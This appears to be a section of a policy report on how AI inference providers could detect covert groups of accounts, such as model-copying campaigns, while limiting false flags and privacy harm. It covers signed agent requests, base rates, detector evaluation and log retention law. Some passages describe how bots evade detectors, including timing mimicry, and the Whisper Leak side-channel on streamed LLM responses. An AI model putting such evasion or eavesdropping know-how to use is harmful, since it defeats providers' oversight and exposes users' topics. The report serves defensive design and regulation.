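The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has imposed a narrower duty since January 15, 2026. It applies to exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The Bureau normally presumes it will refuse a licence, but it will consider an application case by case if the exporter meets several conditions. One is that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The buyer must manage and limit the computing services it sells, expressly including inference.

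The November 2026 rule on remote access gives more data centres a reason to investigate their customers. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves customers from the restricted countries from the compute that serves everyone else. Companies can do this only if they know which customers are from those countries.

If a data centre records beneficial owners, its records could show that two apparently separate customers have the same owner, although none of these measures is aimed at groups of false accounts.

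### Signed requests

Customers can also show a shared origin cryptographically. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets crawlers and AI agents sign the requests they send to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address, usually on its own domain.
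2. The agent adds three headers to each request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests.

A valid signature proves only that a holder of the private key signed the request, not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An agent can abandon one web address and start again at another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this because it is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

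The protocol also has smaller weaknesses. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who observes it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, a company whose key is stolen can only remove it from the published list and wait for websites to refresh their copies.

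An inference provider already recognises its accounts by their passwords or access keys, so signatures would mainly help it group those accounts. An employer could sign the requests from all 5,000 accounts with one key from its own domain. Ten unrelated providers could then recognise the employer without prior arrangement. A reseller could add its own signature next to its customer's, because the draft allows several on one request. The protocol's designers intended it for visits to websites, so these would be new uses.

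Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it examined, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did. Seven published stable software names and address ranges that websites could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Adoption has since grown. Rijo reports that Amazon's agent platform signs its browser traffic and that Google signs some requests, though Google advises websites to keep using address checks by default. A working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests around October 12, but that few carried a signature by the end of that month.

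*FP-Agent* (2026) argues that voluntary systems like this are ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. This is a fair objection to using signatures to catch covert groups, which won't sign. Signatures are more useful for clearing honest groups, which leaves analysts fewer clusters to investigate. But as long as most honest agents don't sign either, a missing signature is little evidence of concealment.

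### Purpose and contradictions

A verified owner can still misuse accounts. For a similar reason, Cloudflare continually checks whether the bots it has verified respect websites' preferences, such as requests to slow down. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced the system in October. An inference provider could likewise compare a group's activity with its stated purpose.

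Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because some cloud services prevent even the provider from seeing the customer's data. The stated purpose is still useful because the provider can use it to predict traffic. A school's accounts should go quiet in the holidays, and a translation firm should receive roughly as much text as it sends. If 300 accounts that supposedly belong to a school stay busy through August and all switch to a new model on the day of its release, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

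Contradictions between what accounts claim and how they behave are stronger evidence of concealed coordination than similarity between accounts. Accounts that claim to be separate businesses may share a payment card. Accounts registered in Portugal may be active only during office hours in another time zone, or their headers may not match the browser they name. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, since one bookkeeper may pay for several shops, a freelancer may work for clients abroad, and privacy software may alter headers. But it is unlikely that all three explanations apply to the same 300 accounts. The provider would need its registration records as well as its billing data to make these comparisons.

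### Can timing tell people from programs?

Some proposals try to settle the question by checking whether a human is present. *Proof of Humanity* (Barros, 2025) proposes that telecom companies certify traffic that comes from people. The companies would link connections to SIM cards and verified subscribers, and estimate whether a session is human from its timing, bursts and connection lengths. The timing test assumes that people are irregular and programs are regular. The paper presents a design without an implementation or test results.

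The irregularity of the gaps between requests can be measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of gaps in each range of lengths. A program that sends a request every 30 seconds has all its gaps in one range, so its entropy is 0. If a person's gaps are spread equally over eight ranges, the entropy is 3 bits. But a program that picks each pause at random from a list of that person's past gaps also scores about 3 bits. An AI agent may be irregular without any attempt at disguise, because it has to wait for websites and tools that respond at different speeds. People, for their part, can be regular when a school timetable or a shift pattern sets their hours.

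Tests by Kang and colleagues showed that timing carries some information, but the agents in those tests weren't trying to imitate people. The claim is therefore plausible for simple programs but weak for programs designed to pass as human.

Even a perfect test would answer the wrong question, because lawful and covert groups can both consist of either people or programs:

| | Legitimate | Concealed coordination |
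|---|---|---|
| People | Students who start an essay the night before it is due | Hired workers who each type through 20 accounts under false names |
| Programs | A hospital's nightly summary of its records | A script that copies a model through 5,000 accounts |

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes the same point about websites, which have both "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". More than half the traffic to sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, according to its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), so treating automation as suspicious would implicate most of that traffic. An IETF presentation on agents describes them as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems put so much effort into detecting automation. The problem is worse for an inference provider's API, where programs send nearly all requests.

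Credentials don't resolve the matter either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a program can use a person's valid login, and that a simple script can use an AI agent's authenticated identity. A phone with a verified SIM card could also run a script.

### Small firms and anonymous speakers

Declarations and signatures may favour large companies, which have lawyers, domains and staff to handle applications. The website Agent Community criticises Cloudflare's programme for verified bots and signed agents on these grounds. An applicant must meet Cloudflare's policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and may drop off the list when it sends little or no traffic. A small firm with occasional traffic could therefore fail to qualify even if it is honest.

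This argument applies more to curated lists than to signatures. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) favours signed requests because they would let any company prove its identity without owning a range of internet addresses, which Meunier and Major describe as expensive to buy and difficult to manage. A new company would still have no reputation, and a provider might trust familiar names more. A logging rule could reduce the advantage of established companies by requiring providers to accept any valid declaration from companies of any size.

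The problem is more serious for anonymous speakers, because a demand to declare an owner could endanger a political dissident who has good reason to hide from a government. Cloudflare describes a trade-off in which a system can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. It also warns that if technology lets users prove a fact about themselves, services may start to require that proof. For example, a service that demanded an Apple or Google account would exclude people who use neither.

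The danger is smaller if a provider never treats silence as evidence of guilt and acts only on contradictions. It also helps to distinguish who is using the accounts from how many people are using them. Someone who uses 300 accounts under false names is hiding an identity, as they would be with one account, but is also pretending to be many people. To detect concealed coordination, a provider needs to know only whether the accounts belong to many people, and anonymous credentials might one day prove that without revealing names.

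Five activists who each use one account under a false name may produce the same records as one person with five accounts. A provider that can't tell the two apart should probably leave such small groups of accounts alone, even though it will miss some concealed coordination.

### Three clusters with the same score

Suppose the provider's search finds three clusters of 300 accounts. In each, a typical pair of accounts is active in 20 windows a week and shares 12 of them, which gives an unweighted similarity of 12/20, or 0.6. All the accounts within a cluster also use the same client program. The other evidence differs:

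| Evidence | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accounts claim to be | Staff and devices of one chain of clinics | Private individuals | 300 unrelated small businesses |
| Payment | One invoice | Free accounts and separate cards | Six cards in total |
| Network | The chain's own network | One mobile company that uses CGNAT | Home connections in 12 countries |
| Declared link | Yes, confirmed through the chain's domain | None | None, and several account holders deny one |
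| Explanation for the timing | Nightly summaries of records | Weekly meetings of a public campaign against a new road | None |
| What happens when an account stops | Its work stops | Its work stops | Another account continues its work within minutes |
| Decision | Accept the group | Take no action | Restrict the accounts and send the case to a reviewer |

Cluster A is coordinated but not concealed. The provider should record the declaration so that the next search doesn't flag the same accounts, and should check it again if the traffic changes. Accepting the declaration means only that the provider doesn't consider the coordination concealed. The clinics might still break the terms of service under their own name, for example if they started to copy the model on a large scale.

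Cluster B hasn't declared anything, but nothing its members claim conflicts with what they do. Their shared prefix comes from the mobile company's network, and the campaign's public meetings explain the shared hours. The provider shouldn't demand their names or slow their service. It would have reason to look again if it found that one card paid for 200 of the accounts, or that all 300 had registered within an hour.

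Cluster C's activity contradicts what its account holders say about themselves. A marketing agency that works for small shops could explain the six cards and the shared program, but it would have little reason to deny the connection or to route work through homes in 12 countries. The accounts also take over one another's work, which suggests that a single controller is dividing up one job. The provider has enough evidence to restrict the accounts while a person examines the case, but it should first save the records and give the account holders a chance to explain. If an agency came forward with contracts from the 300 shops, the provider should restore the accounts and register them under the agency's name.

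## Error rates and what follows a flag

The three clusters of 300 accounts were fairly easy to judge because there was plenty of evidence about each. A provider with 10 million accounts first has to decide which ones to examine that closely, and it will sometimes suspect innocent customers and overlook covert ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of covert accounts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are covert. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are covert:

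$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{TPR} \times \text{base rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Suppose ten groups of 1,000 accounts each coordinate covertly on the invented provider, making up 1 in 1,000 of its 10 million accounts. A detector with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 9,500 of these accounts and 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent ones. Its precision is 9,500 / 109,400, or 8.7 percent, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent.

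Perfect detection would raise the precision only to 9.1 percent. A lower false positive rate helps far more:

| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision, ten covert groups | Precision, one covert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90.5% | 48.7% |

The provider doesn't know how many covert groups it has, so it can't tell which of the last two columns applies. Even the rate of "below 0.1 percent" reported for classifiers that ban accounts for copying could mean nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged customers at a provider of this size.

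A false positive rate also means little without a time period. If the provider ran the 0.01 percent test weekly and the errors were independent, it would flag about 52,000 innocent accounts in a year. In practice the test would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer people but affect each of them more seriously.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer break-ins. It imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only 66 percent of alarms were genuine. At 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about 2 percent. Axelsson also cites studies of control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggest that most operators lose faith in an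 alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Staff may therefore stop checking alarms from a detector with low precision, and so miss real cases.

### Why published accuracy overstates performance

A provider can't assume its error rates will match those in published tests, because detectors usually do worse in use. One reason is that test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that flood a machine with traffic. It was 99.57 percent accurate on a test set in which a third of the examples were attacks. If only 1 in 1,000 connections were an attack, 14 percent of its alerts would be real attacks, and an operator handling 340 connections a second would receive about 7,400 false alerts an hour. A stricter limit for raising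 alerts, chosen to allow about 0.1 percent false positives, would increase the share of alerts that are real attacks to 79 percent, while the share of attacks missed would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11 percent. The stricter limit misses few extra attacks because floods look very different from normal traffic. The trade-off would be much worse for detecting a covert group that resembles an ordinary employer.

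Many tests also include only the kinds of traffic that the classifier was trained on. In *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026) trained classifiers to recognise services such as email and chat on anonymity networks, which hide users' addresses. On one network, I2P, the better classifier had a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across classes) of 88.8 percent. When the researchers left one service out of the training data but kept it in the test, the score fell to 46.1 percent. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the classifier had no correct label for that service. Letting it label traffic "unknown" when its confidence was low didn't help on I2P, because its confidence was rarely low. On another network, a classifier labelled 88 percent of the video traffic it hadn't been trained on as web browsing, with an average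 confidence of 98 percent. The invented provider would have the same problem whenever a new kind of customer appeared.

Even familiar classes are easier to recognise when the training and test data come from the same recordings. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) tested one model on 75 recordings of mobile traffic. The model's macro-F1 was 0.992 with a random split of the traffic and 0.567 when each recording was kept entirely in either the training or the test data. The score fell partly because some applications appeared in only one or two recordings, so the model had never seen them in training. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on one real network and tested them on another, where the best scored only 30 to 40 percent.

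Software updates can have a similar effect. In *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use encrypted traffic to identify which of 195 websites someone is visiting. When they switched the connections to a newer method of agreeing on encryption keys, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and makes the opening messages longer, the accuracy of three classifiers on the same websites fell from 77, 93 and 100 percent to 19, 63 and 36 percent. Classifiers trained on the new traffic did about as well as the old ones had on the old traffic, so retraining solves the problem if someone notices it.

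The labels in the test data may be wrong or incomplete. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, audited 13 public collections of encrypted traffic and found two common faults. Some collections label every connection in a recording as the application under study, including connections that other programs made in the background. Others discard connections whose server name doesn't match the website. In Huang and Yang's own recordings of website visits, discarding those connections left only 13.6 percent of the relevant ones. Classifiers trained on this remainder scored 13 to 43 percentage points lower in balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) when tested on all the relevant connections than when tested on the remainder alone.

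An inference provider could easily make the same mistake. Its examples of covert accounts would mostly be ones it had already caught and banned. A good score on those examples would show that a new detector flags the same kinds of accounts as the old one. Groups that had escaped detection would be labelled in the data as legitimate customers.

Finally, covert groups change their behaviour to avoid detection. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan and colleagues bought traffic from 20 services that sell supposedly undetectable bots. Across half a million requests, the bots evaded one commercial detector 53 percent of the time and another 45 percent. The researchers' method, which looks for contradictions between a browser's traits, cut evasion by almost half, but it also flagged about 3 percent of real users. At that rate, it would flag more than 300,000 of the invented provider's accounts.

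Language models may make new bots even harder for old detectors to identify. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained four traditional classifiers on 13 older collections of social media accounts. The classifiers' macro-F1 was 48 to 68 percent on a 2020 collection and 23 to 36 percent on a 2023 collection that included accounts run by language models. The collections differ in other ways, so language models may not explain the whole difference. A new method that summarises each account's posts scored 94 percent on the 2023 collection, but an operator with only metadata has no posts to summarise.

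*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI web agents on sites protected by tools such as puzzles and Cloudflare's free defences. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors by combining traits of the connection, the request headers and the browser. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot.

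None of these studies tested a detector of coordinated accounts on inference logs, so nobody knows how large the drop would be there. A provider that relies on a laboratory false positive rate of 0.01 percent should at least expect the real rate to be several times higher until its own tests show otherwise.

### Scoring groups instead of accounts

Testing whole groups can raise precision because the base rate is higher among groups that already look coordinated. Suppose the similarity search reduces the 10 million accounts to 1,000 clusters of 1,000 accounts each. Ten of the clusters are covert, and the other 990 are employers, schools and other innocent groups. This raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A test of whole clusters with the original 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 10 covert clusters and 10 innocent ones, for a precision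 of 49 percent.

Clusters also take much less time to review. Reviewing the 109,400 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about ten people a year. One person could review the 20 flagged clusters within a month, even spending a full day on each.

In this example, the ten innocent clusters contain about 9,900 accounts, far fewer than the 99,900 that the provider would wrongly flag if it judged accounts individually. But each error now affects a whole group. A school might lose its service on the morning of an exam, with no colleague whose account still works. A mistake about a shared mobile address could cut off hundreds of unrelated people. The number of accounts in a cluster also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a thousand students who log in together for one deadline provide only one piece of evidence.

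A provider can also identify a group correctly but include accounts that don't belong to it. If a search finds 1,000 covert accounts but also includes 100 innocent ones that used the same reseller, about 9 percent of the suspended accounts will be innocent. The provider should measure errors for groups and accounts separately, and check each account's own link to the group before suspending it.

### Responses and the evidence for them

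The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the provider does next. Hosain and colleagues describe a series of steps for web security, in which a system first observes, then slows traffic, then issues a challenge such as a puzzle or an extra login check, and finally blocks. For logins and payments, they prefer a challenge to a block until several signals agree. For covert groups it makes more sense to ask before slowing anything, because these groups rarely overload the service and a question does less harm to an innocent customer. A logging rule could set out five responses:

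| Response | Evidence it should require | Notice and review |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Similarity that chance and shared schedules don't explain | No notice, but a fixed end date |
| Ask for verification | Similarity and a contradiction in what the accounts claim | A notice that explains the question and offers several ways to answer |
| Slow | Contradictions of two independent kinds, and harm that is still going on | Immediate notice, and review by a person within days |
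| Suspend | A reviewer's finding that somebody is hiding the connection and has broken a specific rule | Written reasons, and an appeal to a different reviewer |
| Report to an authority | Evidence of a particular offence, or a legal duty to report | Notice unless the law forbids it |

Watching flagged traffic is useful because it has little effect on the customer and may show whether the traffic is legitimate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that when hackers are rare, acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting a while before responding. But a copying campaign can collect hundreds of thousands of answers in ten days, which is the main reason to allow a temporary slowdown before the review is complete.

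The steps also work as a sequence of filters. Suppose the provider asks all 109,400 flagged accounts for verification, and 90 percent of the innocent accounts pass but only 10 percent of the covert ones do. That leaves 9,990 innocent and 8,550 covert accounts still flagged, so precision rises from 8.7 to 46 percent. A second, equally effective check would raise it to 89 percent. However, the two checks together would reduce the share of covert accounts caught from 95 to 77 percent. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but a person without identity documents might fail both.

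Human review is necessary before a suspension, but it doesn't reliably correct a weak detector's mistakes. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which people used a small social network for five days and reported accounts they thought were bots. The bots were learning to avoid an automatic detector. Native English speakers achieved an F1 score of 0.516, and the other participants 0.153. Combining the human reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than either alone. The participants were untrained and only 86 actively participated, so professional reviewers might do better. Still, the gap between native speakers and the others suggests that a reviewer may struggle to judge customers from an unfamiliar place. A provider could test its reviewers by including accounts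 it knows to be innocent among their cases.

Reviewers need enough time as well. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, collected a data set averaging about 46,000 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 76,000. A team large enough for the average day would fall far behind on busy days, when staff are most tempted to approve whatever the detector suggests.

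An appeal should let one account holder leave a wrongly flagged cluster. A student can show that her own account is genuine, but she can't vouch for 999 strangers. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent, since it requires online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Those duties apply to services that spread their users' content to the public, so they may not cover a company that only runs a model for its users.

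### The comparison with financial monitoring

Banks have worked with low base rates for decades. Their software flags unusual transactions, staff investigate them, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to a government financial intelligence unit. Ansari looks to this system, and to those for reporting drug side effects and aviation incidents, for lessons on monitoring inference.

Few bank alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had together reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that share applied to all 19, about one alert in 600 would have led to a follow-up. Europol's *From Suspicion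 to Action* (2017) gave a higher figure for the European Union, where about 10 percent of reports led to further investigation.

These figures show what happens when a regulator punishes companies for missing a suspicious customer but not for reporting an innocent one. Companies protect themselves by reporting more, and the authority receives more reports than it can read. A logging rule that fined providers only for missed groups would have the same effect. The figures aren't precision rates, though. An investigator may find an old report useful years later without contacting the bank, and the banks behind the US survey would like lighter duties.

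Monitoring inference differs from monitoring bank transactions in several ways, most of which make it harder. A bank has usually verified its customer's identity, while an inference provider may have only an email address. Money laundering is a legally defined crime, but concealed coordination generally isn't a crime in itself. Banks also report to an established agency with powers to investigate, and there is no equivalent for inference logs.

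US law also forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so that they can't destroy evidence or move their money. If AI providers copied this rule, wrongly reported customers wouldn't know there was a report to appeal. Secrecy might be justified when a provider reports a serious crime to the police, but a provider that suspends an account for breaking its terms can reasonably explain why.

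### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator judging a detector should ask for its false positive rate at a threshold that the provider chooses before the test and then uses in practice. Accuracy and ranking scores such as AUROC aren't enough, because they don't show how many customers the provider will wrongly flag. The regulator also needs the detection rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags nobody has no false positives.

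Proving that a false-flag rate is very low takes a large test. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester would need to check about 30,000 innocent accounts with no false flags. The accounts must also be independent, which 30,000 employees of one company would not be. In the study of flood attacks, one test set had 469,029 examples, but they overlapped so heavily that they held only as much information as about 25,000 independent ones.

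According to the same study, developers usually set the threshold so that the false positive rate on sample data exactly matches their limit. If the limit is 1 percent, the true rate will be above it about half the time. With 20,000 innocent examples, they would have to allow at most 176 false flags, instead of 200, to be 95 percent sure of staying within the limit.

Precision should be reported as a range, because nobody knows the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving it across all plausible base rates, and separately for situations where the rates differ. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of fraudulent websites, does something similar by testing each detector at five base rates from 0.05 to 5 percent. Every detector becomes less precise as the rate falls.

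Results by region and customer type are just as important. Suppose 500,000 of the provider's customers share mobile addresses and have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, while everyone else has a rate of 0.005 percent. The overall rate is just under 0.01 percent, but customers with shared addresses are 20 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Language may create similar gaps. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) cites evidence that bot detectors trained on English data perform unevenly for speakers of other languages. A regulator could set a maximum false positive rate for every large group of customers, and the provider could use different thresholds in different regions to meet it.

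Somebody other than the provider should run the tests. Outside testers could review a random sample of flagged accounts, and 400 would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Missed accounts are much harder to count. In the running example, the detector misses 500 covert accounts, so a random sample of 20,000 unflagged accounts would contain only about one. Appeals don't reveal missed accounts, since people who escaped detection don't complain, and they undercount false flags because many innocent customers never appeal. The testers would have to create covert groups, with the regulator's permission, and see how many the provider finds. Those groups should vary in size and skill, because a detector that catches a group of 1,000 clumsy accounts may miss a group of 20 careful ones.

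Testers should also publish how they split their data. Sharma and colleagues suggest a quick check that uses a very simple model to predict the labels from one identifier, such as the name of the recording. On their mobile data, the identifier alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.983 with a random split. For an inference log, testers could try the same check with the network prefix or the customer's name. If either one predicts the labels, testers should keep whole customers or networks out of the training data.

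Testers would need to repeat these tests after any major change to the detector or to common client software, and probably at least once a year. The provider could publish the error rates but keep the exact traits and thresholds confidential, so that covert groups don't learn how to avoid detection.

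## What the logs reveal and how exposure can be reduced

Even if a provider never flagged an innocent customer, it would still hold a log of when 10 million account holders used its models, from which networks and how heavily. This exposes everyone in the log, including the large majority whose entries no analyst ever examines.

### What traffic discloses without content

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who watches an encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can often tell whether a person is asking a language model about a chosen topic. Most chatbots send an answer while the model is still writing it, one or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the text but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the text inside it. The sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between packets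 vary with the topic.

The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to each model 100 times, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets and tested them on unseen versions of the question. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100 percent is perfect and guessing gives about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models.

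McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. Recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the eavesdropper finds.

| Model | Tokens per message | Best score | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
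| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The 100 percent figures are less certain than they look. Judging by the published numbers, each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100 percent" means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. A single error would have reduced the projected precision at 5 percent recall to about 1 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. But they tested single questions, and longer conversations would probably give an eavesdropper more information.

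The researchers also tested three defences. Adding random text to each message reduced the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in batches of five reduced another model's score from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, although batching worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake packets reduced one score from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. After they warned the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied.

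The ten-field log described earlier reveals less than this because it holds one total for each answer, not the size of every packet. But even a total can be informative. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the number of output tokens helped reveal which language a model had translated a text into.

The other fields reveal more as they accumulate over months. An account that is inactive every week from Friday evening to Saturday evening may belong to an observant Jew, and one that connects from a hospital's network every third Tuesday may belong to a patient. Logging the serving site is a particular problem at the edge, because a nearby site usually handles each request, so the log becomes a rough record of where the person was. A central cloud service with a few large data centres doesn't create such a record.

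*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that traffic from cameras, locks and voice assistants can expose a household's daily routine even when it is encrypted. The survey found 531 papers on detecting devices and activities, but only 38 on preventing such detection.

### Recognising people by their activity

Activity records can also identify people after an operator has replaced their names with codes. In *Access Granted, Privacy Lost* (2026), Ellis and Lin examined Microsoft Teams, a workplace messaging program, on their own laboratory network. They found that it sends packets of recognisable sizes when a user becomes active, types or sends a message. An observer can therefore record three yes-or-no signals over time without decrypting anything.

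Ellis and Lin simulated 16 office workers with four working styles, such as steady or intermittent, and generated ten eight-hour days for each. They then had a program compare one unlabelled day with profiles built from the others.

| Information used | Right worker ranked first | Right worker in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Number of events only | 44.5% | 72.7% |
| Number and timing of events | 54.7% | 89.1% |

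For the most distinctive worker, the signals reduced the uncertainty from 16 candidates to the equivalent of fewer than three. Workers with the same style were often impossible to tell apart. The workers were simulated, with differences in style built in, so workers in real offices could be easier or harder to identify.

The other fields in a log can quickly narrow the search. If 160 of the invented provider's 10 million accounts share a network prefix and one in ten of those uses the same client program, 16 candidates remain. Somebody who knew a colleague's working hours could then make a reasonable guess at which of the 16 codes was the colleague's.

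### Stored logs as a target

Anyone who gains access to a stored log can look back over months of activity, whereas an eavesdropper sees only what is sent while they are watching. One risk is that thieves get hold of the log. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories, was open to the internet.

Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles in training. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered users of its free and ordinary paid plans, and most API customers, even if they had deleted their chats, which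 OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education plans. It also did not affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers. OpenAI's promise to delete other customers' data later did not protect that data from the order.

OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the newspapers had named.

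A separate dispute concerned logs that OpenAI held anyway. The newspapers wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles, and in November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, and that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, but the court rejected this offer and the company's privacy objection.

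The court had reason to issue these orders, since a company that deletes its logs might be destroying evidence against itself. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspapers accused OpenAI of doing this when they asked for sanctions in July 2026. But the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the case. Logs that a provider keeps to find covert groups could also become evidence in a divorce, a tax investigation or a dispute between an employer and its staff.

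### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an inference log if its records relate to people whom somebody could reasonably identify. It still applies after the provider replaces names with codes, as long as the provider can reverse the process. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states agreed in October on a negotiating position that would keep the regulation's current definition of personal data and add new wording on pseudonyms.

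Three of the GDPR's principles matter most here. Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, so the provider would have to justify each of the ten fields. Purpose limitation generally bars the provider from using data collected to detect covert groups for an incompatible purpose, such as advertising. Storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise the records once it no longer needs them. The provider can rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud to keep some security logs, but it has to weigh that interest against its customers' rights.

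A law that forced providers to keep logs would face a further test. The closest precedents concern phone and internet companies. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework on retention* recalls that a 2006 directive made these companies record the source, destination, time and location of communications for between six months and two years. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as a particularly serious interference with fundamental rights. Later rulings, which Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, summarise in a briefing for the European Parliament, set different limits for different purposes:

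| Purpose | Records of who communicated, when and where | Internet addresses of senders |
|---|---|---|
| National security | General retention possible | General retention possible |
| Serious crime | Only targeted retention | General retention possible |
| Ordinary crime | No retention duty | General retention possible only if nobody can combine the addresses with other data to learn about private lives |

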